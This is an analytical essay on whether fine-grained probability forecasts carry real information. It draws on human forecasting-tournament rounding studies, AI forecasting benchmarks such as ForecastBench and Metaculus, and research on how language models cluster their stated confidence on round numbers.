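| Original forecast | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
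|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Rounding made superforecasters' forecasts less accurate across the whole probability scale, with the largest proportional losses near 0% and 100%. This is partly because scores there are smaller, so the same absolute loss is a larger share of the score. But rounding reduced accuracy even between 43% and 56%, where critics would expect the digits to be least meaningful.

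For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the typical question. Under the logarithmic score, the median improvement was 7.5%, even after the researchers changed forecasts of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. These forecasters were often overconfident, and rounding partly corrected for that. The improvement therefore doesn't rule out real differences among the forecasts that were rounded to the same value.

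Friedman has said that numbers help most with very small probabilities. The Early Warning Project estimates the risk of mass atrocities, and its *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* quotes him as finding that forecasters can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 2% chance. The rounding results support a weaker claim, because seven equal bins turn both 2% and 5% into 7.1%. If such events hardly ever happen, that makes the forecasts less accurate, even if events given a 2% chance happen as often as events given a 5% chance.

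The official list gives a more direct test, because its lowest bin covers only about 1% to 5%. In the 2015 draft by Friedman and colleagues, rounding within that bin worsened the median score by just 0.4% for superforecasters and improved it by 3.6% for all forecasters. Superforecasters' mean score worsened by 27%, again because of a few questions with tiny scores. Surprisingly, in the next bin up, rounding every forecast between 5% and 20% to about 12.5% improved the mean score by 20% for all forecasters and by 8% for superforecasters. This is probably because most of these events didn't happen, so lowering a forecast from 15% or 20% usually improved its score.

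### How many bins a forecaster can use

Friedman and colleagues measured usable precision with a threshold called $B^*$. They rounded a set of forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on, and tested each time whether the rounded forecasts were significantly worse than the originals. $B^*$ is the smallest number of bins at which the loss was not statistically significant. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in score by size and checks whether the ranks of the losses add up to significantly more than the ranks of the gains.

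They calculated $B^*$ for each of 375 questions, pooling everyone who answered, and for each person, pooling all their questions. Across questions, it averaged 6.1 with a standard deviation of 4.4, and it exceeded seven on 42% of them. Across superforecasters, it averaged 11.3 with a standard deviation of 5.6. Eleven equal bins are each about nine percentage points wide. The published article gives no average for all forecasters, but in the 2015 draft it was 3.8.

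These figures suggest that an ordinary person can distinguish about four levels of probability and an excellent forecaster about eleven, but there are several reasons to interpret them cautiously.

$B^*$ depends on the amount of data. People who answered more questions had higher thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of a larger sample. The average person in the draft had answered 93 questions. By the estimates in the previous section, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with evenly spread forecasts might need about 430 separate events before the loss from rounding to even three bins could be distinguished from chance, and about 2,400 for seven. A low $B^*$ may therefore mean only that a person answered few questions. It is the finest scale at which the data show a loss from rounding, and the person may be able to distinguish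 more levels than that.

The threshold for a single question has a different weakness. All forecasts on one question share the same outcome, so they can't show whether events given 5% happen less often than events given 10%. Suppose everyone gives 5% to an event that doesn't happen. With nine equal bins, the lowest midpoint is 5.6% and rounding makes the forecasts less accurate. With ten, the lowest midpoint is 5% and rounding changes nothing, so $B^*$ is 10. If everyone had said 10%, $B^*$ would have been 5. In this example, $B^*$ reflects only how close the forecasts were to the outcome. The draft's data are consistent with this. The average forecast's distance from 50% and the spread of the forecasts together accounted for 61% of the variation in $B^*$ across questions, and adding 24 labels for region and topic raised this by only four percentage points.

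The signed-rank test can also show a loss when rounding helps. If a person says 95% a hundred times and is right 80 times, rounding to 83.3% makes the score slightly worse in the 80 cases and much better in the other 20, so the average Brier score improves by 0.02. But because the test uses ranks, the 80 small losses outweigh the 20 large gains, and the result is that rounding made the forecasts significantly worse. An overconfident forecaster can therefore have a high $B^*$ without much fine-grained information.

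Some of these problems push $B^*$ down and others push it up. The gap between 3.8 and 11.3 is good evidence that superforecasters' numbers lose more from coarsening, but neither value should be used as a recommended number of levels for people or AI systems.

### Who gained from precision

Friedman and colleagues used regression to find which attributes were associated with a high $B^*$. Their fullest model covers 1,307 people and estimates the effect of each attribute with the others held constant.

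| Attribute | Change in $B^*$, in bins | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Median Brier score better by one standard deviation | +1.74 | Yes |
| One standard deviation more questions answered | +1.09 | Yes |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | +0.65 | Yes |
| Working in a team | +0.52 | Yes |
| One standard deviation more revisions per question | +0.41 | No |
| One standard deviation more forecasts that were not multiples of ten | −0.06 | No |
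| One standard deviation higher numeracy | −0.04 | No |
| One standard deviation more education | −0.02 | No |

Four measures of reasoning ability and thinking style made no significant difference either. Removing these four, along with education and numeracy, from the model reduced the share of variation it explained by only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence against the old idea that intelligence analysts divide into "mathematicians" and "poets", and that the poets should be excused from giving numbers.

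The project assigned training and teams at random, so those two effects are probably causal. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The 0.65 bins in the table are in addition to any effect the training had through better Brier scores.

About 49% of all forecasts were multiples of ten, and another 25% were other multiples of five. People who used numbers other than multiples of ten more often did not have a higher $B^*$ than others of equal accuracy. The draft had reported a small positive effect, which disappeared in the published version. This result matters for any system that can print any number of digits.

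This finding is compatible with a well-known passage in the book *Superforecasting*, which Econlib (2015) quotes, though the two may seem to conflict. According to the book, forecasters who used single percentage points were more accurate than those who used fives, who were more accurate than those who used tens. More accurate people tend to use finer numbers, but among equally accurate people we learn nothing further from the habit, and a forecaster can't become more accurate by switching from 70% to 71%.

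According to the same passage, superforecasters lost accuracy even when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest five points. In the journal article on that test, Mellers and her co-authors reported a significant loss for superforecasters at steps of ten points, and for other forecasters only at steps of about 33. A loss at steps of five is plausible, but it would be so small that it would be hard to establish with a few hundred questions. The tournament data don't show that the last digit of a whole percentage carries information, even for the best forecasters.

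### How far the results carry

All the volunteers in the tournament gave numbers, and the researchers then simulated the effect of a verbal scale on those numbers. An experiment that randomly assigned people to use words or numbers might have a different result, for instance if choosing a number made people think harder. Friedman and colleagues reply that such an experiment could not be scored, because nobody can say whether an analyst who writes "high confidence" means 70% or 90%. They add that an analyst has to place a judgment somewhere on the scale before choosing the right official term.

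Rounding to the midpoint can also overstate the loss. If most forecasts in the upper half of the scale are close to 100%, a reader who knows this will take "we assess" to mean more than 75%. The researchers repeated the analysis using each bin's average forecast instead of its midpoint. According to a footnote in the 2015 draft, the losses were smaller for most groups but remained statistically significant. Rounding to the average leaves the overall level of the forecasts unchanged, so a loss is much better evidence that the differences within a bin carried information than a loss from midpoint rounding would be.

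Most forecasts covered only a few months. Volunteers made them an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the data can't show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead. Within the tournament, precision helped less on longer-range forecasts, but it still helped. In the draft, Friedman and colleagues looked separately at forecasts made at least 83 days before closing. Superforecasters' median loss from rounding these was 1.3% with the official terms, 5.6% with seven equal bins, 21% with three and 63% with two.

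The volunteers weren't a representative sample of professional analysts, who have more training and work more closely with colleagues. The researchers expect professionals to do at least as well, which is reasonable given the effects of training and teamwork, but the tournament results can't confirm it. The tournament also covered only future events, whereas analysts often judge whether something is already true, such as whether a state has a secret weapons programme.

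### Adding noise instead of rounding

An alternative to rounding is to add random errors to the forecasts and see how large the errors must be before the score gets worse. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, by the forecaster niplav (2023), tries this on data from several forecasting platforms. niplav had two main objections to rounding. First, it can improve a forecast by luck, as when 75% becomes 77% and the event happens, so in small samples the score jumps up and down as the bins widen. Second, very coarse rounding on the log-odds scale turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the score of anyone who was doing worse than chance.

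niplav's method converts each probability to log-odds, adds a random amount between $-\sigma/2$ and $\sigma/2$, converts it back and calculates the logarithmic score. It repeats this many times, averages the results, and searches for the width $\sigma$ at which the score has become worse by 0.01. A smaller $\sigma$ is supposed to mean that the forecasts are more precise.

| Source of forecasts | Noise width $\sigma$ |
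|---|---|
| Metaculus, a public forecasting website | 1.19 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project, individual forecasts | 1.50 |

niplav gives these widths in bits, but the worked example fits natural logarithms. On that scale, the Metaculus figure means that noise could move a 50% forecast anywhere between about 35% and 65%. The threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, as niplav suspects, and a stricter one would have given smaller widths.

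A deeper problem is that the measure ignores whether the forecasts were right. If a forecast has log-odds $x$ and the outcome is $y$, the logarithmic penalty equals $\ln(1+e^x) - yx$. Noise $\varepsilon$ that averages zero leaves the average of the second term unchanged. The expected extra penalty is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\ln(1+e^{x+\varepsilon})\right] - \ln(1+e^x) \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,\sigma^2}{24}$$

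and the outcome $y$ has dropped out. Two of niplav's own test sets illustrate this. Both contain the forecasts 80%, 40%, 65% and 90%, but every outcome in one set is the reverse of the outcome in the other. The average penalty is 0.47 in the first set and 1.31 in the second, which is far worse than chance. Noise adds exactly the same expected penalty to both, so the method would call them equally precise.

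Apart from sampling error, the widths in the table thus depend only on how close the forecasts were to 0 or 100%. Even pure guesses, if spread evenly over the whole scale, would give a $\sigma$ of about 1.2, almost the figure for Metaculus. Despite its jumps, rounding is the better test of the information in forecasts, because the change in score depends on whether outcomes follow the stated numbers.

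niplav also describes an earlier rounding exercise on Metaculus data by a user called tenthkrige. Judging by the chart, the website's own weighted prediction lost accuracy at finer steps than the plain community forecast did. If that is right, a better way of combining forecasts can make finer distinctions meaningful, though niplav had no access to the underlying numbers.

### How much of the false-precision objection survives

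Part of the objection is that forecasters' finer distinctions are arbitrary. The tournament results show that distinctions finer than two or three bins are not. For distinctions finer than seven bins, the evidence is strong for superforecasters but weak for other forecasters. It is still unclear whether differences of a single percentage point are meaningful.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) describe the worry about readers as "illusions of rigor", in which decision makers treat a number as more scientific than it is. Rounding experiments can't show whether this happens, since a number can be both informative and overtrusted. Mellers conceded to the Early Warning Project that concerns about false precision can be real, but argued that coarse scales throw away the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters.

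The search for Osama bin Laden shows why the dispute has lasted. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at between 35% and 95%, and Obama wondered whether the numbers were disguising uncertainty rather than informing him. As Friedman and colleagues recount in the draft, the CIA had first told him there was a "strong possibility". He sought a more explicit estimate, and only then learned that the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, thought 60% and another official 95%. Morell explained the gap by saying that the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The numbers were too far apart for anyone to trust their last digits, but they revealed a disagreement that "strong possibility" had hidden.

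The draft also argues for keeping numbers in an analyst's own notes even if the final report uses words. An analyst who thinks an event is 30% likely and then sees weak evidence for it can move to 32%. Both values are "unlikely" on the official list, so an analyst who records only the word can't record the change, and several such changes in a row could be lost.

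## AI forecasts of real events

In the human tournament, rounding forecasts reduced accuracy most for the most accurate forecasters. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters, so some of the small differences between their stated probabilities are probably informative too. This is an inference, because no published study appears to have rounded AI forecasts of real events and scored them again, or counted how many distinct values such forecasts use.

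### How accurate the systems are

ForecastBench is an ongoing test with 500 yes-or-no questions per round. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates the other half from data series. One such question is whether a share price will be higher on a later date. People and AI systems have mostly answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question.

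In January 2026 superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 on this adjusted score, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They equated the gap to about a year of progress and projected that models would close it in November. But by July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Tests of the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. These results are consistent with equal accuracy but don't prove it.

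The human forecasts in this comparison are old. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's public files, that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that forecasts from another one-off round would also go out of date. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of human forecasts is a real weakness.

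Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters (Pros) and AI bots the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten Pros answered 99 of the questions put to the bots, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then took the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. A score of −1 means that the bots' probability for the actual outcome was roughly 1% lower, in relative terms, than the Pros'.

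| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Both 2026 gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. For example, the spring score has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Individual bots trail the Pros by a little more than the team does. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

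*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Summer Cup, which people can also enter. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged in November that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A chatbot's forecast is therefore probably somewhat weaker than the leaderboards suggest.

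### Equal accuracy can hide different precision

Two forecasters can have the same score even if one makes fine distinctions but is biased and the other makes coarse distinctions at the right average level. An experiment by Turtel and colleagues illustrates this. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Using the Brier score as the reward improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165.

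The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate where the improvement came from. Lower bias improved the original score by 5.8%, better information about outcomes by 3.7%, and less random noise by 0.4%. When they used the logarithmic score as the reward instead, final accuracy was almost the same, but better information contributed only 1.3% and noise reduction 2.6%. In both cases, more than half of the gain came from correcting bias, which doesn't require finer distinctions between events. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters' average accuracy and still lose less accuracy than they do when forecasts are rounded.

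Turtel and colleagues also plotted how often each version of the model used different parts of the probability scale. The model gave many more low probabilities after training, which made sense because only 28.5% of the test events happened. These plots are the nearest published evidence on how AI forecasters use the scale, but they don't show whether a forecast of 12% means something different from a forecast of 15%.

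### What rounding would probably cost

By the earlier estimates for calibrated, evenly spread forecasts, rounding to seven equal bins would worsen the Brier score by about 0.0017. That is a tenth of the 0.017 gap between models and superforecasters in January. Rounding to the seven official US intelligence terms would worsen the score by about a fifth of that gap, rounding to three equal bins by more than half of it, and rounding to two bins by more than all of it. If the gap was equivalent to a year of progress, rounding to seven equal bins would set a system back by five or six weeks.

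Real forecasts are not spread evenly over the scale. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%. Suppose a system's forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 5%. Rounding to the midpoints of seven equal bins changes them all to 7.1%, which is higher than any of the original forecasts. This raises their average Brier score of 0.024 by 0.0024, making it 10% worse, compared with 1% for forecasts spread evenly over the whole scale.

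Most of this loss comes from a badly placed midpoint. Rounding the same forecasts to their average of 2.5% would reduce the loss to 0.0002.

The Brier score is also a poor measure of skill at this end of the scale. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test in which half of the questions have a 50% base rate and half concern rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gave the base rate for every question would score 0.149. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve this only to 0.125, and a forecaster without that foresight could easily make up the difference on the other questions. The paper recommends reporting calibration and the logarithmic score as well.

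### When the precision belongs to a market

Using ForecastBench to test precision has a serious confound, because the prompt for a market question can include a market price. The benchmark records this price on the day the question set is built, ten days before forecasts are due. If the price is 3.7% and a model answers 3.7%, rounding the answer to 7.1% will usually make it less accurate, but the information lost came from the traders who set the price.

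Seeing the market price makes a very large difference to the models' scores. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus compares the results on the benchmark's index, which equals $100(1-\sqrt{B})$ for an adjusted Brier score $B$. Higher scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 50.

| Forecast | Typical index score | Equivalent Brier score |
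|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price | 51.5 | 0.24 |
| Baseline models with the price | 68.1 | 0.10 |
| The price from the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

These models barely beat a constant forecast of 50% without the market price. Even when given the price, they do worse than they would by repeating it. Nearly all the information lost by rounding their forecasts would therefore be information from the market.

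It is harder to tell how much outside systems rely on market prices. One anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Dominus cautions that this resemblance doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster should often agree with a good market. Outside teams also don't publish their prompts, and their systems may look up live prices. Cassi uses prices explicitly. Bastani and colleagues write that it compares its forecast with the market price and, if the two differ substantially, lets a language model revise the forecast. This improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

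The superforecasters also had the market price, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The important question is whether a forecaster adds anything to that price. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more recent than the price in the prompts. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market by 0.022 and 0.017 in tests without that correction. Considering these two separately is fair because others had singled them out beforehand. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint from Vaticinus Research, covered 25 rounds and reached the conclusion in its title, but it also found that superforecasters added far more information than the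 LLMs.

For most AI entries, if rounding the forecasts on market questions made them less accurate, that would be weak evidence that the system itself made meaningful distinctions. Rounding tests should mainly use questions for which no market price was available.

### A test that the public files would allow

ForecastBench publishes its forecasts and outcomes, so anyone could run the missing test. For each system, a researcher would count the distinct forecast values, round the forecasts to two, three and seven bins and to steps of ten and five points, and calculate the Brier and logarithmic scores each time. The researcher should do the rounding twice, once to each bin's midpoint and once to the average forecast in the bin.

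The questions generated from data series are the best place to start because their prompts contain no market price. The paired baseline runs would also be useful, and Dominus counts 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts with and without the price. If rounding worsened the score by 0.004 with the price and by 0.001 without it, most of the useful precision would have come from the market. But these baseline models forecast poorly without the price, so a small loss from rounding their forecasts would be weak evidence about a system that can search the web.

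For systems that always see the market price, one could round only the difference between the system's forecast and that price. If the market price implies 36% and the system forecasts 43%, rounding the seven-point difference to the nearest ten gives 46%. If such rounding did not make the forecasts less accurate over many questions, the exact size of the system's adjustments would carry little information beyond the nearest ten points.

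There is enough data to test seven bins, but not to test much finer ones. By the earlier estimate, detecting the loss from using seven equal bins may take about 2,400 independent events, and detecting the loss from steps of five points may take about 19,000. Dominus found entries with up to 3,076 resolved market questions. Questions from data series can each have up to eight forecasts for different dates, but their outcomes are related. If the stock market falls, dozens of questions about share prices may resolve the same way, so a researcher would have to treat each such group as one unit. A season of the Metaculus tournament has 297 scored questions of several types, which is enough for only a very coarse comparison.

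### Where the unround numbers come from

Even a positive result would leave open whether the precision came from the model's replies or from the way they were combined. Many forecasting systems calculate the number they publish from several replies, and the calculation can produce digits that no reply contained.

xAI's ForecastBench entry, for example, averaged eight forecasts per question, according to Bastani and colleagues. Suppose the eight replies are 60%, 65%, 70%, 70%, 70%, 75%, 75% and 80%. All are multiples of five, but their average is 70.6%. Averages of eight such replies can take values 0.625 points apart, so the system has eight times as many levels available as the model uses.

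These new levels can be informative, since averaging varied replies can recover differences that rounding hides in each one. But combining replies can improve forecasts even without extra digits. Turtel and colleagues took the median of five replies, which always equals one of the five and so adds no new values. The untrained model's Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.179, and its discrimination rose from 0.725 to 0.742. Combining the replies reduced their random error, so the system could rank events better.

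Adding more forecasters also creates more possible values, but it can make the forecast worse. In spring, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did clearly worse. Wilson reports that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, even though the ten best almost matched the Pros.

Statistical recalibration, such as the Platt scaling in *AIA Forecaster*, also produces unround numbers. If a model gives only 60%, 70% and 80%, multiplying the log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$ turns these into 66.9%, 81.3% and 91.7%. The results look more precise, but there are still only three levels of confidence. Cassi told Bastani and colleagues that it skips this step because current models are already broadly calibrated.

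Some systems calculate the probability of an event with a formula instead of asking the model for it. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and chooses a label for how strongly it supports or opposes an outcome. A fixed formula turns the labels into numbers and combines them with a starting probability. In a simplified example, the starting probability is 20%, which is odds of 0.25. One label doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, so the final odds are 0.4 and the forecast is 28.6%. The model made only two coarse judgments, so the forecast's decimal place comes from the arithmetic.

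Still, Chen and colleagues found that their method did better on most measures than asking the same model for a single overall forecast from the same evidence. Several coarse judgments about different pieces of evidence can together distinguish more cases than one coarse judgment about everything. But the result doesn't show that the last digit of 28.6% is useful, because the comparison changed the whole forecasting method, not just the number of digits.

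A reader who always gets the output of a complete system can reasonably judge the system's precision as a whole, but that judgment doesn't apply to a single reply from the model inside it. If the system's fine distinctions come from averaging eight replies, a user who asks the same model once doesn't get them. A thorough rounding test would score the individual replies, the combined forecast and the recalibrated forecast separately.

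### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 changes to a basic forecasting prompt. They gave 100 ForecastBench questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The basic prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%, and one of the changes told the models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers".

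Forecasts were slightly less accurate with the instruction. The Brier score rose by 0.011 in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, and by 0.007 in a simpler comparison of 389 pairs of forecasts. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The main result would have passed the usual 5% threshold on its own, but with 37 prompts, about two would pass by chance on average. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the instruction reduces accuracy, and it gives no sign of an improvement.

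If the loss is real, it is too large to come from random changes in the last digit. Changing a calibrated 70% forecast to 72% raises the expected Brier score by 0.0004, and random errors would need a standard deviation of about eight to ten percentage points to raise it by 0.007 to 0.011. The instruction may have affected the forecasts more broadly. Their average rose from 45.3% to 47.9%, which would reduce accuracy if the forecasts were already too high.

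The four models were also weak forecasters by current standards. Their Brier scores across all prompts ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, not far below the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so extra digits had little information to convey. The result agrees with the finding that when people use unround numbers, this doesn't by itself make their distinctions more informative. The experiment is worth repeating with models that now forecast about as well as superforecasters, checking both their scores and whether they follow the instruction.

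## Experiments that change the scale a model answers on

Researchers can change the scale instead of telling a model to avoid round numbers. For example, they can ask for a whole number from 0 to 20 rather than 0 to 100. If a model can distinguish many levels of confidence, a coarse scale should make its numbers less informative. Dai and Wang tested this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models.

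The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test of knowledge in 57 subjects), 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number, from no confidence at the bottom of the scale to certainty at the top. Dai and Wang converted every number to a range from 0 to 1, so 15 on the 0–20 scale counts the same as 75 on the 0–100 scale.

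### How few numbers the models use

| Model | Commonest value | Its share of answers | Share of the three commonest | Distinct values | Right at the commonest value | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 | 85% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 | 79% | 78% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 | 76% | 72% |
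| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 | 83% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 | 71% | 68% |

On the 0–100 scale, most of the values a model used were rare, so the count of distinct values overstates the variety of its answers. Entropy accounts for this by measuring, in bits, how evenly the answers are spread. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to $2^H$ equally common levels. The reported entropies ranged from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 bits for Maverick, equivalent to about two to four levels. Seven equally common verbal categories would have an entropy of 2.81 bits.

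The reported entropies are somewhat too low for the paper's other figures. If GPT-5.2 gave one value in 42.1% of its answers and one of three values in 85.3%, the entropy must be at least 1.85 bits, but the paper reports 1.42. The minimum entropies calculated from these shares are equivalent to 2.6 levels for Gemini, 4.0 for Maverick, and between the two for the other models. So the models probably still use fewer levels than a seven-word scale offers.

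Entropy doesn't measure discrimination. A model that gives a confidence of 100 whenever it is right and 0 whenever it is wrong has perfect discrimination but at most one bit of entropy, while a model that outputs a random whole number from 0 to 100 has 6.66 bits of entropy and no discrimination.

The hit rates in the table show that all six models were right less often than their most common confidence rating implied. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it rated 95, ranging from 89% on MMLU to 81% on TruthfulQA. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, with a range from 83% to 75%. The most common rating is also of little use for picking out better-than-usual answers, since the hit rate at that rating was only one to four percentage points above the model's overall accuracy.

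By the earlier rounding formula, moving Gemini's 100 to 92.9%, the midpoint of the top seventh of the scale, changes the expected Brier score on those answers by

$$(0.929-0.79)^2-(1-0.79)^2\approx-0.025$$

Coarsening would improve the score by correcting some of the overconfidence. Dai and Wang give hit rates only for each model's most common value, so their results can't show whether 95 means something different from 90.

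Other models show the same clustering on simpler tasks. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight values, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

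This clustering matters to anyone who wants to accept confident answers and send the rest to a person. On the film reviews, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the others 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user would have had to reject 39.7%, because many answers shared the next confidence value and had to be kept or rejected together.

### Why the numbers are round

A model might say 95 so often because its confidence is about the same on most questions, or because 95 is a common way to write high confidence. Dai and Wang tried to separate these explanations by using irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, for instance, the equivalent of 95% is about 69, and multiples of five have no special meaning.

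The models used round numbers less on these scales, but still far more often than by chance. Multiples of five made up 94% of GPT-5.2's answers on the 0–100 scale and 77% on the 0–73 scale, where they are a fifth of the available numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, they made up 58% to 68% of answers, depending on the model. The clustering therefore comes partly from a habit of writing certain numbers.

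The models also sometimes gave answers outside the scale. On the 3–38 scale, 8.6% of GPT-5.2's answers and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's were counted as out of range. The true shares may be higher, because Dai and Wang counted an answer only if it missed the range by more than 5% of the scale's width. That rule leaves out an answer of 39 on the 3–38 scale or 100 on the 0–97 scale, so the reported rates on 0–97, about 1% or less, could leave out many answers of 100.

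Raising the lower limit tests whether a model adjusts to what the numbers mean. On a scale from 60 to 100, an answer of 80 means 50%, so a model that adjusted would use the whole range, but the models' answers bunched more tightly near the top. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers spanned about 12 points on 0–100 but only about three on 60–100, where Qwen3-30B's spanned little more than one. A scale from 20 to 100 did not significantly affect how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but every model did worse on 60–100.

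Dai and Wang suggest that clustering comes from how often different numbers appear in training text, which is plausible because people favour round numbers too. As evidence, they measured the token probabilities of Maverick and Qwen3-235B on MMLU. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five received 92% and 94% of the measured probability. On the 0–20 scale, they received 67% and 70%, even though they make up a slightly larger share of the available numbers.

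The token probabilities show how strongly a model favors round numbers, but not why. The model's answers are drawn from these probabilities, so the two would match whatever the cause. A direct test would be to change how often particular numbers appear in the training text and check whether stated confidence changes too. The irregular scales remain better evidence than the token probabilities, because they show that models keep choosing round numbers even after those numbers lose their usual meaning.

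### The case for a scale from 0 to 20

Dai and Wang recommend replacing the 0–100 confidence scale with a 0–20 scale. They compared five scales on the original six models and an older one, Llama-3-8B. Their main measure was metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates a person's or model's own right answers from the wrong ones. Researchers first developed this measure for people.

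To calculate it, the researchers label each stated confidence "high" or "low" using a fixed cut-off. If $H$ is the share of right answers with high confidence and $F$ is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, the sensitivity is

$$\text{meta-}d' = z(H)-z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong answers have high confidence, the sensitivity is 1.35. If the two shares are equal, it is zero.

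Dai and Wang also divide this number by a measure of performance on the task itself, to account for differences in difficulty. They call the ratio metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 is meant to show that confidence captures everything the model could know about its own accuracy. However, their formula for the task measure also uses stated confidence, so the two parts of the ratio are less separate than the name suggests.

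| Scale | Average efficiency | 95% interval | "High" with a cut-off of 0.9 | "High" with a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.74 | 5 | 5 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.73–0.81 | 10 | 10 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.78–0.86 | 19–20 | 20 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.73–0.81 | 46–50 | 48–50 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.72–0.80 | 91–100 | 96–100 |

All seven models did significantly better on the 0–20 scale than on 0–100. Efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini and from 0.71 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B. Each model answered the same questions on every scale, and the significance tests compared those answers directly, so a difference can be significant even where the intervals in the table overlap. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 gained 0.03 at each of three levels of randomness in its output and with each of three versions of the prompt.

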